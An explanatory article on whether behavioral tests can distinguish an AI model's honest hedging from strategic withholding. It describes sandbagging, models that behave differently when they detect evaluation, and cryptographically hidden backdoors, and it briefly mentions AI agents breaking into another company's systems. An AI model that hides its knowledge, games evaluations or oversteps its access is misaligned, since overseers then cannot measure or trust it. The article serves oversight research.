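# Can behavior alone show whether an AI model's hedging is honest or strategic?

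## Hedging, hidden knowledge and what an overseer can observe

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is and answers a question by producing one of those continuations. Some of its answers are hedges, such as "I am not sure", "it could go either way" or "50%". A model can hedge because it lacks the answer, which is how people usually interpret a hedge. It can also hedge when it has the answer, because its training favored vague replies or because withholding the answer brings an advantage. Researchers call performance below a model's real ability on a test "sandbagging", and withholding an answer for advantage by hedging is one form of it.

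Suppose a company asks two models whether a 40,000-line program contains a hidden way around its password check. Both reply, "I cannot say." One model has gone through the code and found nothing that settles the question. The other has found the bypass and is 97% confident that it works. The company asked because nobody there has the time or skill to read the code.

The company's next step should depend on whether the model is ignorant or withholding what it knows. If it is ignorant, more time, better tools or a more capable successor should help. If it is withholding, a more capable successor may have more to withhold, and every test of its skill at finding flaws will underestimate that skill. In that case, the company would also have reason to doubt the model's answers to other questions, including those that sounded definite.

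### How a hedge passes a consistency check

An overseer who doesn't know the right answers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for tasks where humans cannot judge individual answers. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Fluri and colleagues also suggested that such checks might expose lies, on the assumption that consistency is easier for a model to maintain when it tells the truth.

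Hedging is a problem for that assumption because few answers are easier to keep consistent than "50%". In the simplest check, negation, the company asks for the probability that the program contains a bypass and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that it contains none. The two answers should sum to 100%. The ignorant model and the informed model that is hiding what it found both reply 50% each time, so both pass with answers that sum to exactly 100%.

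The scoring rule of Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, makes the trouble precise. They treat a model's probabilities as prices and ask how much profit a trader could lock in by betting against them, whatever turns out to be true. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, the guaranteed profit is

V(a, b) = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

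Whenever a and b sum to 1, as with 97% and 3% or 50% and 50%, the expression in the brackets equals 1 and V is 0. A pair fails if V is 0.01 or more, which is about the score of 50% and 60%. An informed model that is candid but a little sloppy might reply 97% and 10%. Both figures point firmly to a bypass, so the company learns what it needed to know, but V is about 0.022 and the pair fails. Real forecasters are sloppy in this way. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed on 58% of the negation pairs that Paleka and colleagues built from prediction-market questions, while a model that always replied 50% would have failed on none.

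More checks help, up to a point. Paleka and colleagues use ten and remark that a model answering 50% to everything passes three of them. The formulas for the other seven show that it passes four more and fails three. It fails the conditional probability check, for example, because P(A) × P(B given A) should equal P(A and B), but a constant 50% makes the first 0.25 and the second 0.50. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model without a coherent picture of the world will find it hard to pass a wide variety of checks. But a model can easily be coherent by treating unrelated claims as independent coin tosses. If it gives 50% to a bypass, 50% to a memory leak, 25% to both and 75% to at least one, it satisfies the conditional rule too. To do this, it has to follow the logic of the questions, but it doesn't have to reveal anything about the code.

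Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. Across the forecasters they tested, violations of the conditional rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the prediction-market questions. But these were ordinary models asked to forecast as well as they could, so the result is weak evidence about a model with a reason to withhold what it knows.

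Confident answers can be uninformative as well. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that any assignment of yes and no to a list of questions is perfectly negation-consistent as long as each question's negation gets the opposite answer. The theorem concerns classifiers that read a model's internals, but the same algebra applies to the answers a model gives.

Penalizing 50/50 replies directly would penalize the honest ignorant model as much as the withholding one, and the ignorant model could avoid the penalty by picking a side at random. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, cite a related argument by Kalai and colleagues that guessing is the best policy when accuracy scores give no credit for abstaining. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a similar penalty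 when they trained a small classifier to pick out true statements from a model's internals. Negation consistency alone allowed what they called a "degenerate solution", 50% for both a statement and its negation, so they added a penalty equal to the square of the smaller probability. That penalty is 0.25 at 50/50 and 0.0009 at 97/3. It is sensible for a classifier whose questions all have definite answers.

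Developers also use agreement as a training reward. Test-time reinforcement learning samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that match the majority, again without needing the correct answers. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), this reward favors whatever the model already prefers, and training collapses the model onto its initial majority answer. If that answer were "I cannot say" and the scheme counted it as an answer, training would probably make the hedge more common, regardless of what the model knew.

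### Policy, knowledge state and three kinds of hedge

A model's **policy** is the rule that assigns a probability, π(y | h), to each possible reply y after any conversation h. After the password question, a model might have π = 0.90 for "I cannot say", 0.06 for "probably not" and 0.04 for all other replies. A **transcript** is the full record of questions and replies in a test. It shows which replies the model gave, but an overseer can only estimate their probabilities from it.

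A model's **knowledge state** is what it knows and how confident it is in each answer. The ignorant model above is 50% confident, and the informed one is 97% confident. The knowledge state does not appear in π(y | h). Two models can have different knowledge states but the same probabilities throughout π, and then no test of their replies will tell them apart.

An **honest hedge** is a noncommittal reply that reflects the model's real lack of confidence, such as the ignorant model's "I cannot say." In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) measure how well a model's wording matches its confidence. They draw many replies to the same question and take the model's confidence in an assertion to be the share of those replies that do not contradict it. They compare this share with how sure the wording sounds, with "possible" standing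 for 40 to 55% and "certain" for anything above 90%. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated. OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before they trained it to hedge faithfully and 0.78 afterwards.

The measure is limited here because it estimates confidence from replies. If the informed model answers "I cannot say" in all of a hundred draws, the sample contains no statement about the bypass, so the 97% does not enter the calculation.

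A **strategic hedge** is a noncommittal reply that a model gives because it pays, while being more confident than it says. Suppose the informed model has read that the company will restrict any model that proves good at finding security flaws, and it says "I cannot say" to avoid the restriction. **Trained-in hedging** looks the same from outside but involves no plan. Suppose human raters consistently preferred cautious replies to questions about security, and the model now produces "I cannot say" whenever the topic comes up, at 50% confidence and at 97% alike. It is easy to see how this could happen. One version of the training by Eikema and colleagues attaches a stock phrase such as "It is possible" to the end of each answer, chosen to fit the model's confidence. Attach the same phrase to every answer, and the training would presumably teach a hedge that carries no information. (Whether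 a motive could be present without making any difference to behavior is a harder question than these examples suggest.)

A mismatch between words and confidence is therefore weak evidence of strategy. It is also very common, since ordinary models don't use phrases like "probably" and "I think" very consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They took each hedge phrase to mean the average confidence a model had when using it, then checked whether that average held for new questions. For GPT-5, it was off by 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from a different one.

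Hedging also differs from refusal. "I won't help with that" doesn't reveal what the model knows, whereas a hedge is a claim, true or false, about the model's own confidence. The two can be hard to tell apart, since "I cannot say" may mean "I don't know" or "I am not allowed to". Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use a set of test cases in which a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing the answer. That denial is a lie, even if the reason for it is good, whereas declining would have been truthful. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before any user's question, may show whether a failure to answer comes from lack of ability or from a safety rule.

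In an honest error, the model commits to an answer, believes it, and is wrong. The wording of such errors usually contains no warning. Sadi and colleagues asked five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. They found that 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifying the replies also took care, because the two raters had both marked many replies that only asked for the missing detail as wrong answers. The team later reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

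### What an overseer may have

How much of this an overseer can work out depends on their access to the model. The table lists access levels from least to most. Its last column gives the nearest category from Charnock and colleagues, who classify access as black-box (questions and outputs), grey-box (limited access to internals) or white-box (full access), and treat information about the model separately.

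| What the overseer has | What it allows | Behavior alone? | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of transcripts | Reading and counting replies to questions that someone else chose | Yes | Information about the model |
| Free choice of questions | Follow-ups, rewordings, the same question many times over | Yes | Black-box |
| Reply probabilities | Reading π(y \| h) directly for chosen replies | Yes | Grey-box |
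| The right to modify the model | Adding noise or further training, then testing again | No | Grey-box or white-box |
| Internal activations | Inspecting the numbers that the network computes on the way to a reply | No | Grey-box to observe, white-box to change |
| Training data and earlier versions | Finding out what training rewarded, and when a habit appeared | No | Information about the model; black-box for querying earlier versions |

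Other schemes divide the evidence differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) puts saved earlier versions of a model under white-box access, together with weights and training data, while Charnock and colleagues list the ability to query them as black-box. The division here is based on whether the evidence concerns the policy of the model under test. Transcripts are samples from that policy, and reply probabilities are the policy itself for particular replies. A modified model has its own policy. Two models with identical policies could still differ in their activations and training history.

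Reply probabilities count as behavior because an overseer could estimate them by asking the same question often enough. If the informed model says "yes, there is a bypass" with probability 0.01, then 10,000 independent samples will contain about 100 such replies, and the estimate will have a standard error of about 0.001. Outsiders often cannot get the probabilities directly, and the service that Sadi and colleagues used returned empty probability fields on every call. Direct access saves the effort of sampling and exposes replies too rare to find with any practical amount of sampling. That can be a large practical gain, but direct access reveals nothing that unlimited questioning would not. A **behavioral test** is therefore any procedure whose verdict depends only on transcripts, including one that chooses each question based on the previous reply.

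Outside investigators sometimes get less than this. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions fixed in advance. Goyal and colleagues report that they could not query the main model involved.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. They generate it in the same way as the answer, so in the notation above it belongs to the reply y. An overseer who can read it has a longer transcript, not the view inside the model that people tend to take it for. Charnock and colleagues likewise list raw chains of thought under black-box access, while noting that they can help to distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from the true limits of a model's ability. If the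 informed model writes "the bypass is in the login routine, but I will say I don't know", it reveals that it is hiding what it knows, and an overseer who sees only the final answer will miss this. If it writes "nothing in this code settles the question", the extra text doesn't help the overseer tell which model wrote it.

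## Why identical policies cannot be told apart

Suppose the ignorant and the informed model from the password example have exactly the same policy. No behavioral test can then separate them, and the argument for this has three premises:

1. The test's verdict depends only on the transcript.
2. After every conversation that the test can reach, both policies give each reply the same probability.
3. One model hedges honestly and the other strategically.

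It follows that the test flags the honest model exactly as often as the strategic one.

The first two premises are enough to show that the rates are equal. The third is needed to show that the test fails, because equal rates for two honest models would not be an error. The proof doesn't depend on whether two models can differ in honesty while always behaving identically, which is a question about belief and motive.

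### The proof for tests that adapt

The result is nearly obvious for a fixed list of questions, but it also holds for a skilled examiner who chooses each question based on the last reply, presses where the model wavers and returns to old topics in new words. Premise 2 already excludes the slip that many people expect from a liar under such questioning, because a liar who slips has a different policy from an honest witness.

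At turn t, the tester asks question xₜ and the model gives reply yₜ. The record hₜ contains all questions and replies through turn t. A test consists of two rules. The choice rule c(x | h) gives the probability that the tester asks x next after record h. The verdict rule v(h) gives the probability that the tester flags the model after the complete transcript h. If the tester never randomizes, both rules take only the values 0 and 1. The honest policy is π and the strategic policy is σ. The test produces record h with probability P(h) when the model follows π and Q(h) when it follows σ.

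Before the first question there is only one possible record, the empty one, and it has probability 1 for both models. Now suppose that P and Q agree on every record of t − 1 turns. One more turn multiplies each by two further factors:

P(hₜ) = P(hₜ₋₁) × c(xₜ | hₜ₋₁) × π(yₜ | hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Q(hₜ) = Q(hₜ₋₁) × c(xₜ | hₜ₋₁) × σ(yₜ | hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

P(hₜ₋₁) and Q(hₜ₋₁) are equal by supposition. The choice factors are equal because the tester has the same record in hand and applies the same rule to it. The reply factors are equal by premise 2. So P and Q also agree on every record of t turns. Since they agree at zero turns, they agree at one, hence at two, and so on for a test of any length. (If the test has no fixed length, "stop here" can count as one of the tester's possible questions.)

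The probability that the test flags the honest model is the sum of P(h) × v(h) over all complete transcripts h. For the strategic model, it is the sum of Q(h) × v(h). Because P equals Q, the test is equally likely to flag either model.

A follow-up question cannot distinguish two models with identical policies. Suppose the ignorant model and the informed model both answer the password question with "I cannot say" 90% of the time. Whenever that happens, the tester asks which side the model would take if it had to bet, and both models choose "no bypass" half the time. If the tester flags any model that hedges and then bets on "no bypass", each model is flagged with probability 0.90 × 0.50 = 45%. A different follow-up would change this probability by the same amount for both models.

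Starting new conversations doesn't help either. The model then has access to only the new conversation, while the tester remembers all of them. So π and σ depend on only part of the record, but the three factors still match.

### Suspicion before and after the test

Suppose the company starts out 10% confident that it has the strategic model and 90% confident that it has the honest one. It runs the test and gets a transcript that has probability p under either policy. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in the strategic model should now be

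0.10p / (0.10p + 0.90p) = 0.10.

The p cancels whatever the transcript contains, so a million further questions would also leave the company's estimate at 10%. If the model writes "I would rather not be drawn on that", the tester may well grow suspicious, but an honest model with the same policy writes that sentence just as often.

In practice the company would consider more than two possibilities, and testing can then reduce its suspicion somewhat. Suppose it is 90% confident that the model is honest, and assigns 5% to a strategic model with the identical policy and 5% to a careless strategic model that would reveal itself as strategic in 99% of tests. The model passes a test. The three possibilities now have weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.0005, so the total probability of a strategic model falls from 10% to 5.3%. Further tests can lower it only to 0.05/0.95, or 5.26%, because they rule out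 the careless model but don't change the odds between the perfect imitator and the honest model. How low the company's suspicion can go therefore depends on how likely it thought a perfect imitator was before the test, and it has to base that estimate on something other than the transcripts.

### What the premises leave open

Premise 1 allows the tester a great deal. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of AI agents rely too much on final scores and should study the actions that produced them. In one of their examples, two agents repair a program so that it passes all its tests. One finds the underlying fault, and the other writes special cases for the exact inputs the tests use. Their scores are identical, but anyone who reads the edits can see the difference.

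Cherep and colleagues state the point in terms of identification. A property is **identifiable** from some kind of data if different values always give different data, so that someone with unlimited data could work out the value. Whether a repair is sound is not identifiable from pass rates, but it may be from the full record of edits.

This is a good reason to collect more than scores, and it doesn't conflict with the argument above, since a transcript is already the full record. Their definition covers properties of the policy, such as robustness, so two agents with the same policy are equally robust. But whether a hedge is honest also depends on the model's knowledge state, which is not part of the policy. A richer record therefore helps distinguish models with the same score, but not models with the same policy. For those, the tester would need evidence from outside the transcript, such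 as the model's internals, its training history or the effect of changing the model.

Premise 2 is much harder to satisfy. Two separately trained networks almost never agree exactly on the probability of every reply, so the result strictly applies only to an ideal case. Its practical importance depends on how much of it still holds when the premise is only roughly true.

### Policies that are nearly equal

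The natural measure of how far apart two policies are under a given test is the **total variation distance** between the transcripts they produce:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum, over all transcripts h, of |P(h) − Q(h)|.

It is 0 when the two models produce every transcript with the same probability and 1 when they have no possible transcript in common. It also limits what any verdict rule can achieve. The detection rate is the probability of flagging the strategic model and the false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging the honest one, so the first minus the second is the sum of v(h) × (Q(h) − P(h)). The tester makes this as large as possible by flagging every transcript that is more probable under Q and no other. The sum then equals the total amount by which Q exceeds P. Since P and Q each add up to 1, Q's excess on some transcripts equals its shortfall on the rest, and each is half of the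 total difference. Hence

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

Suppose a test has one question, and the tester records only whether the model hedges. The honest model hedges with probability 30% and the strategic one with probability 32%, so the total variation (TV) distance between them is ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. The best rule is to flag every hedge as strategic, which catches the strategic model 32% of the time and wrongly accuses the honest one 30% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same limit as an error rate. If both models are equally likely beforehand, no test can have an error rate below ½ × (1 − TV), which is 49% here, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

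Small differences between policies add up over repeated questions. Srivastava proves that if one question gives a distance of TV, then m independent questions give a distance of at most 1 − (1 − TV)ᵐ. For 100 questions with a distance of 0.02 each, the limit is about 0.87, but the actual distance for hedging rates of 30% and 32% is only about 0.17. The limit can be reached when a single reply is enough to identify the policy, but a single hedge is never enough. The tester has to count hedges, and a small difference in the rate may be hard to distinguish from random variation.

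How many questions would that take? A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and to demand an 80% chance of detection. If the honest rate p₀ is known and the strategic rate is p₁, the usual approximation for the number of questions is

n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. With hedging rates of 0.30 and 0.32, n is about 3,300. In that many replies, the honest model would hedge about 990 times, with a standard deviation of 26, and the strategic model about 1,056 times, with a standard deviation of 27. A tester who flags any model with 1,034 or more hedges would wrongly flag the honest model about 5% of the time and correctly flag the strategic model about 80% of the time.

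The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Separating 30% from 31% takes about 13,000 questions, and separating 30% from 30.1% takes about 1.3 million. These figures assume that the replies are independent. If the questions instead come in batches of ten about the same program, and hedges within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the tester needs 1.9 times as many, or about 6,200 for the original two-point gap. Catching a strategic model that withholds only a little therefore takes many questions, though a company with automated testing could certainly ask a few thousand.

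### The honest set

The larger difficulty is that the tester has to know the honest rate. The tester could estimate it by putting the same questions to a reference model, which would require about 6,600 questions for each model. That is still feasible, but the reference model would have to be honest and have the same knowledge as the model under test. A tester who could obtain such a model and be sure it met both conditions would have little need for the test.

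Without a reference, the tester cannot tell from a 32% hedging rate whether a model is honest or strategic. An honest model that knows slightly less than expected would hedge 32% of the time, and one that knows slightly more might hedge 28%. The tester is therefore comparing the strategic policy with the **honest set**, which contains every policy an honest model could have, whatever it knows.

A usable test must have a low false-alarm rate for every policy in this set, because the tester doesn't know which of them an honest model would have. Suppose the tester allows a rate of at most 5% for each policy. If the strategic policy is in the set, then some honest model has exactly that policy, and the test flags that model at most 5% of the time. By the theorem above, the test flags the strategic model equally often, so the detection rate can't exceed 5%, which is no better than flagging one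 model in twenty at random. If the strategic policy is just outside the set, the detection rate can exceed 5% by at most the total variation distance to the nearest honest policy.

Two hypothetical models get the same 1,000 questions about software flaws. Model A knows 680 of the answers, gives them, and hedges on the other 320. Model B knows 800 but hedges on the same 320 questions as model A, honestly on the 200 it doesn't know and strategically on the other 120. If the two also respond alike to every follow-up, model B's policy is in the honest set. Even with unlimited questioning, the company could learn everything about that policy without learning whether the model knows 680 answers or 800. The data therefore identify the policy but not the knowledge state behind it.

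How many strategic policies can pass as honest therefore depends on the size of the honest set. The set need not contain every conceivable policy, because an honest model's hedges have to fit with everything else it does, and some combinations of replies would be very improbable for any honest model, whatever it knew. But if almost any pattern of ignorance is possible, the set is large and can include many strategic policies.

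The tester can shrink the set by assumption. Suppose the company decides, from experience with similar models, that an honest one would hedge on 25% to 31% of these questions. A rate of 32% would then fall outside the range, and about 13,000 questions would be enough to detect this by the standard above. But the result depends on the assumed range being right. If an ordinary, unanticipated gap in the new model's training data pushes its honest hedging above 31%, the tester will wrongly conclude that the hedging is strategic, and asking more questions will make that conclusion look more certain.

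### Policies that agree only where they are tested

Two policies can also match on every question in a test and differ elsewhere. This is probably the more familiar worry about AI evaluation, and *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes it. This paper and Srivastava's are both single-author preprints, so the parts a reader can check by hand deserve the most weight.

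Santos-Grueiro asks whether behavior under test can reveal a model's "alignment hypothesis", meaning the hidden goals or values that determine how it acts in all situations. His theorem has three assumptions. The tester observes behavior only on a finite set of conversations. Some possible policies respond to a cue correlated with being under test, such as the wording of the system prompt. Two hypotheses have policies that behave identically on the tested conversations but differently on others. Under these assumptions, no behavioral test confined to the tested conversations can identify which hypothesis is true.

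The proof multiplies probabilities turn by turn, as above, and averages over the values of the cue. It is sound but short, because the last assumption is already that the policies agree in every case the tester examines. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to believe that real models meet this assumption. It is also weaker in one respect than the result for identical policies, because a tester who asks the right new question can separate two policies that differ somewhere.

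A simulation in the same paper shows how much an agent's failure rate could differ between testing and deployment. The agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. Visible guardrails always line the bridge in testing, but are present only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava whether or not there are guardrails. Another takes a safe route when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional one 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional one 48.4%.

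Santos-Grueiro then built a language model of this kind from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. He trained it on roughly 1,500 examples to output a "refuse" label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when it announced deployment. On new questions with the same two system prompts, it gave the intended label every time. He takes this as evidence against the hope that training naturally avoids such conditional policies. The experiment does show that they are easy to produce on purpose, but it doesn't test whether ordinary training produces them unintentionally.

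The model was also sensitive to wording. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts but kept their meaning, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and produced no valid label in two thirds of them. It refused at similar rates in both conditions, in 458 of the 1,440 cases meant as evaluation and 501 of the 1,440 meant as deployment. It had apparently learned the exact wording of the cue and could not tell the two situations apart without it. A tester who varied the prompts would have quickly noticed something odd. A more capable model might recognize an evaluation in any wording, but this experiment is not evidence of that.

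He also derives a limit on how much a model's behavior can differ between testing and deployment. It depends on the mutual information I between the cue and the situation, which measures how much the cue reveals about which of the two the model is in. If testing and deployment are equally likely beforehand, then

TV(behavior in testing, behavior in deployment) ≤ √(2I),

with I in natural units, where a perfectly reliable cue has I = ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the model's best cue is right 60% of the time. Then I is about 0.020, and the probability of any given behavior can differ between the two situations by at most 20 percentage points. If the cue is right only half the time, I is 0 and the model has to behave the same way in both. This is a practical argument for making tests resemble real use as closely as possible.

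The limit covers only part of the hedging problem. It applies to a model that feigns ignorance during testing and shows its skill after deployment. A model that says "I cannot say" in both situations has a difference of 0, so it satisfies the limit no matter how much it is hiding.

### Rare behavior and the cost of finding it

Srivastava quantifies a similar situation, in which a model behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs. These inputs make up a small fraction ε of the test questions and a larger fraction δ of the questions in deployment. The triggers need not be part of any plan. In one of his examples, a self-driving car's test set contains little snow, but its owner lives where it snows all winter.

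If a tester draws m questions at random and the unusual behavior appears on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance of missing it is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−mε). Asking ln(1/η)/ε questions is enough to bring that chance down to η. For a 95% chance of seeing behavior that appears on 1 input in 10,000, ln(20) × 10,000, or about 30,000, questions are enough. For 1 input in 1,000, the example in the paper, the number is 2,996.

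These figures assume that the tester recognizes the behavior whenever it appears. With the password model, a tester would recognize a reply that described the bypass, but not a strategic hedge among honest ones, since one "I cannot say" looks like any other. If the tester recognized the behavior only one time in ten, the number of questions needed would rise to about 300,000, and no number would be enough if the tester never recognized it.

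Srivastava's main theorem for random questioning limits how well the tester can estimate the harm in deployment. Let L be the difference in average loss between trigger and ordinary inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, the expected error of any estimate is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The argument again uses total variation distance, which is at most ε between the two models for one random question. After m questions, an overlap of at least (1 − ε)ᵐ remains. The tester therefore puts the estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true values at least ½ × (1 − ε)ᵐ of the time. Each such estimate is off by at least δL/2, half the distance between those values. Suppose triggers make up half of all deployment questions but only 1 in 10,000 test questions, and L is 1. After 1,000 random questions, the average error is still at least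 0.11. For comparison, the unsafe model's true loss is at least 0.5 higher than the safe model's.

In the worst case, choosing the questions helps the tester only a little. Srivastava considers triggers scattered over the inputs in a way that looks random to the tester, so that each new question, however it is chosen, has the same probability ε of hitting one. After m questions the chance of a hit is at most mε, which is 10% for 1,000 questions when ε is 1 in 10,000. The corresponding minimum error is (εL/4) × (1 − mε), or about 0.00002 with the figures above. It is so small because triggers scattered this evenly are also rare in deployment and do little harm there.

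The triggers that worry people are usually not scattered at random, which makes the adaptive theorem less alarming. A model that withholds what it knows about security flaws does so on questions about security flaws, so a tester who suspects this can ask only those questions. If a tenth of them bring out a recognizable slip, asking 30 gives about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Srivastava notes that his results describe worst cases and do not imply that typical models contain such triggers. The proofs of the results used here are elementary, but the proof of a later theorem in the paper, on inspecting a model's internals, contains abandoned calculations and a correction partway through.

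### Differences that no feasible test can find

Cryptography can hide triggers from a tester who chooses questions freely, even if those triggers are common in deployment. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is the standard work on this. It defines a backdoor as a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change a model's output by slightly changing its input. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could deliver a model that is accurate on every check the bank runs, then sell applicants a small alteration to their applications that guarantees approval.

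The relevant notion is **computational indistinguishability**. Total variation distance measures how well the best possible test can distinguish two distributions, however long the test takes to run. Cryptographers count only tests that run in a reasonable time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n, such as the length of the secret key. Two families of distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such test, the difference between how often it outputs "yes" on one and on the other shrinks faster than every inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n² and so on).

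Two policies can therefore be far apart by the first standard and indistinguishable by the second. Suppose they differ only in conversations that contain a particular random 128-bit key. A tester with unlimited time will eventually try the right key and see the difference, but trying every key at a billion attempts per second would take about 10²² years. Premise 2 is strictly false for such a pair. However, it is true for the conversations that a real tester has a realistic chance of reaching, so that tester is no better off than if the policies were identical.

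Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any training procedure can be modified to produce backdoored models that no efficient tester can tell from normally trained ones by asking questions. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that these "one-way functions" exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography relies on them. Under more specific assumptions, they also prove that for certain simple kinds of network, the tester can't detect the backdoor even by examining the complete model. Unlike the two preprints, their paper appeared at FOCS, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

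Applying these results to hedging requires care because they concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than models that hold conversations. More importantly, they concern a trainer who plants the backdoor deliberately. Such a trainer could presumably try to make a model hedge on every question about security unless the question contains the key, and the company that asked about the password check would then have no practical way to get the answer by questioning the model. A model that picked up a habit of withholding during ordinary training has no secret key, and there is no reason to expect its habit to be this well hidden. Even a deliberate attacker can't always hide a backdoor this well. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a single-author preprint, that an attacker who works only through the labels of the training data can't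 install a trigger rule that is infeasible to reconstruct, provided the defender has the model's weights and enough labeled examples of the trigger.

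## Belief and motive as rival explanations of the same hedge

A choice depends on belief and payoff together, and a simple payoff model shows how far one can stand in for the other.

Suppose the model can either assert an answer or hedge. A correct assertion earns r, a wrong one costs c, and a hedge earns h. If p is the model's confidence that its answer is right, and it does whatever pays best on average, it asserts when

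p·r − (1 − p)·c > h.

Suppose a model gains r = 1 for a correct assertion and loses c = 3 for a wrong one. An honest model that gives its answer a probability of p = 0.6 expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 from asserting it and h = 0 from hedging, so it hedges. A strategic model with p = 0.9 expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from asserting, but it gets h = 0.7 from hedging, perhaps because the company restricts models that prove too skilled, so it hedges too.

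A tester who sees the hedge and knows r and c can conclude only that h is at least 4p − 3. Any level of confidence is consistent with this. For example, a model that is 99% sure will hedge at these stakes if the reward for hedging is at least 0.96.

### Varying the stakes

The tester can learn more by asking the same question at different stakes. Each model has a cost of error at which it stops asserting:

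c* = (p·r − h) / (1 − p).

| Reward for a correct answer | Honest model (p = 0.6, h = 0) | Strategic model (p = 0.9, h = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | stops at c = 1.5 | stops at c = 2 |
| r = 2 | stops at c = 3 | stops at c = 11 |

When r = 1, the two models' thresholds are close, and the strategic model looks slightly bolder. Doubling the reward widens the gap, because c* rises by p/(1 − p) for each unit of r. This ratio is the model's odds of being right, which are 1.5 for the honest model and 9 for the strategic one. Measuring one model's threshold at two different rewards is therefore enough to work out p, and the formula then gives h.

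This works only if h stays fixed. Suppose the company watches high-stakes questions more closely, so that h, the benefit of hedging, grows with the reward r. A model with p = 0.9 and h = 0.75r then has thresholds of 1.5 and 3, the same as the honest model's.

A strategist with a fixed h can also behave as if its thresholds were 1.5 and 3. At r = 2 and a cost just above 3, it would then hedge and earn 0.7 when asserting would be worth about 1.5 to it, so it gives up about 0.8 on that question. It gives up more when the stakes are higher, but it will still do this if it expects to lose even more by being found out. Its policy on these questions is then in the honest set, and the theorem for identical policies applies.

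In practice, testers also can't be sure of r and c. They can write "a wrong answer loses 3 points" into a question, but the model may not value the points, or may not value them in proportion. If it doesn't, the thresholds are weak evidence of its confidence.

### Payoffs that depend on the truth

Besides a fixed h, the calculation assumes that a point is worth the same to the model whether or not the program contains a bypass. Economists call this assumption state-independent utility, and without it nobody can infer a person's beliefs from their bets.

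Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralyzed by a serious illness. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he is still paralyzed in a year, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. If money were worth the same to her either way, this would mean that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money far more if he recovers and they can spend it together. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), shows that if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, the same limit means that she gives him only a 10% chance.

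This is because her choices depend on belief multiplied by value. If we divide her probability for one outcome by some number and multiply the value of money in that outcome by the same number, she finds every bet exactly as good as before, so a complete record of her choices among bets would not separate her beliefs from how much she values money in each outcome.

The same thing can happen with the password question. Let a point be worth w₁ to the model if there is a bypass and w₂ if there is none. For the assertion that there is one, c* now rises with r at the rate

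[p / (1 − p)] × (w₁ / w₂),

and the tester can measure only this product. A model that is 90% confident, with points worth a sixth as much to it if the bypass exists, has a rate of 9 × 1/6 = 1.5. With h = 0, it asserts and hedges at exactly the same stakes as an honest model that is 60% confident. Such a difference in value is not far-fetched. If a bypass exists, somebody may well discover it later and the company may then replace the model, after which its points are worth little.

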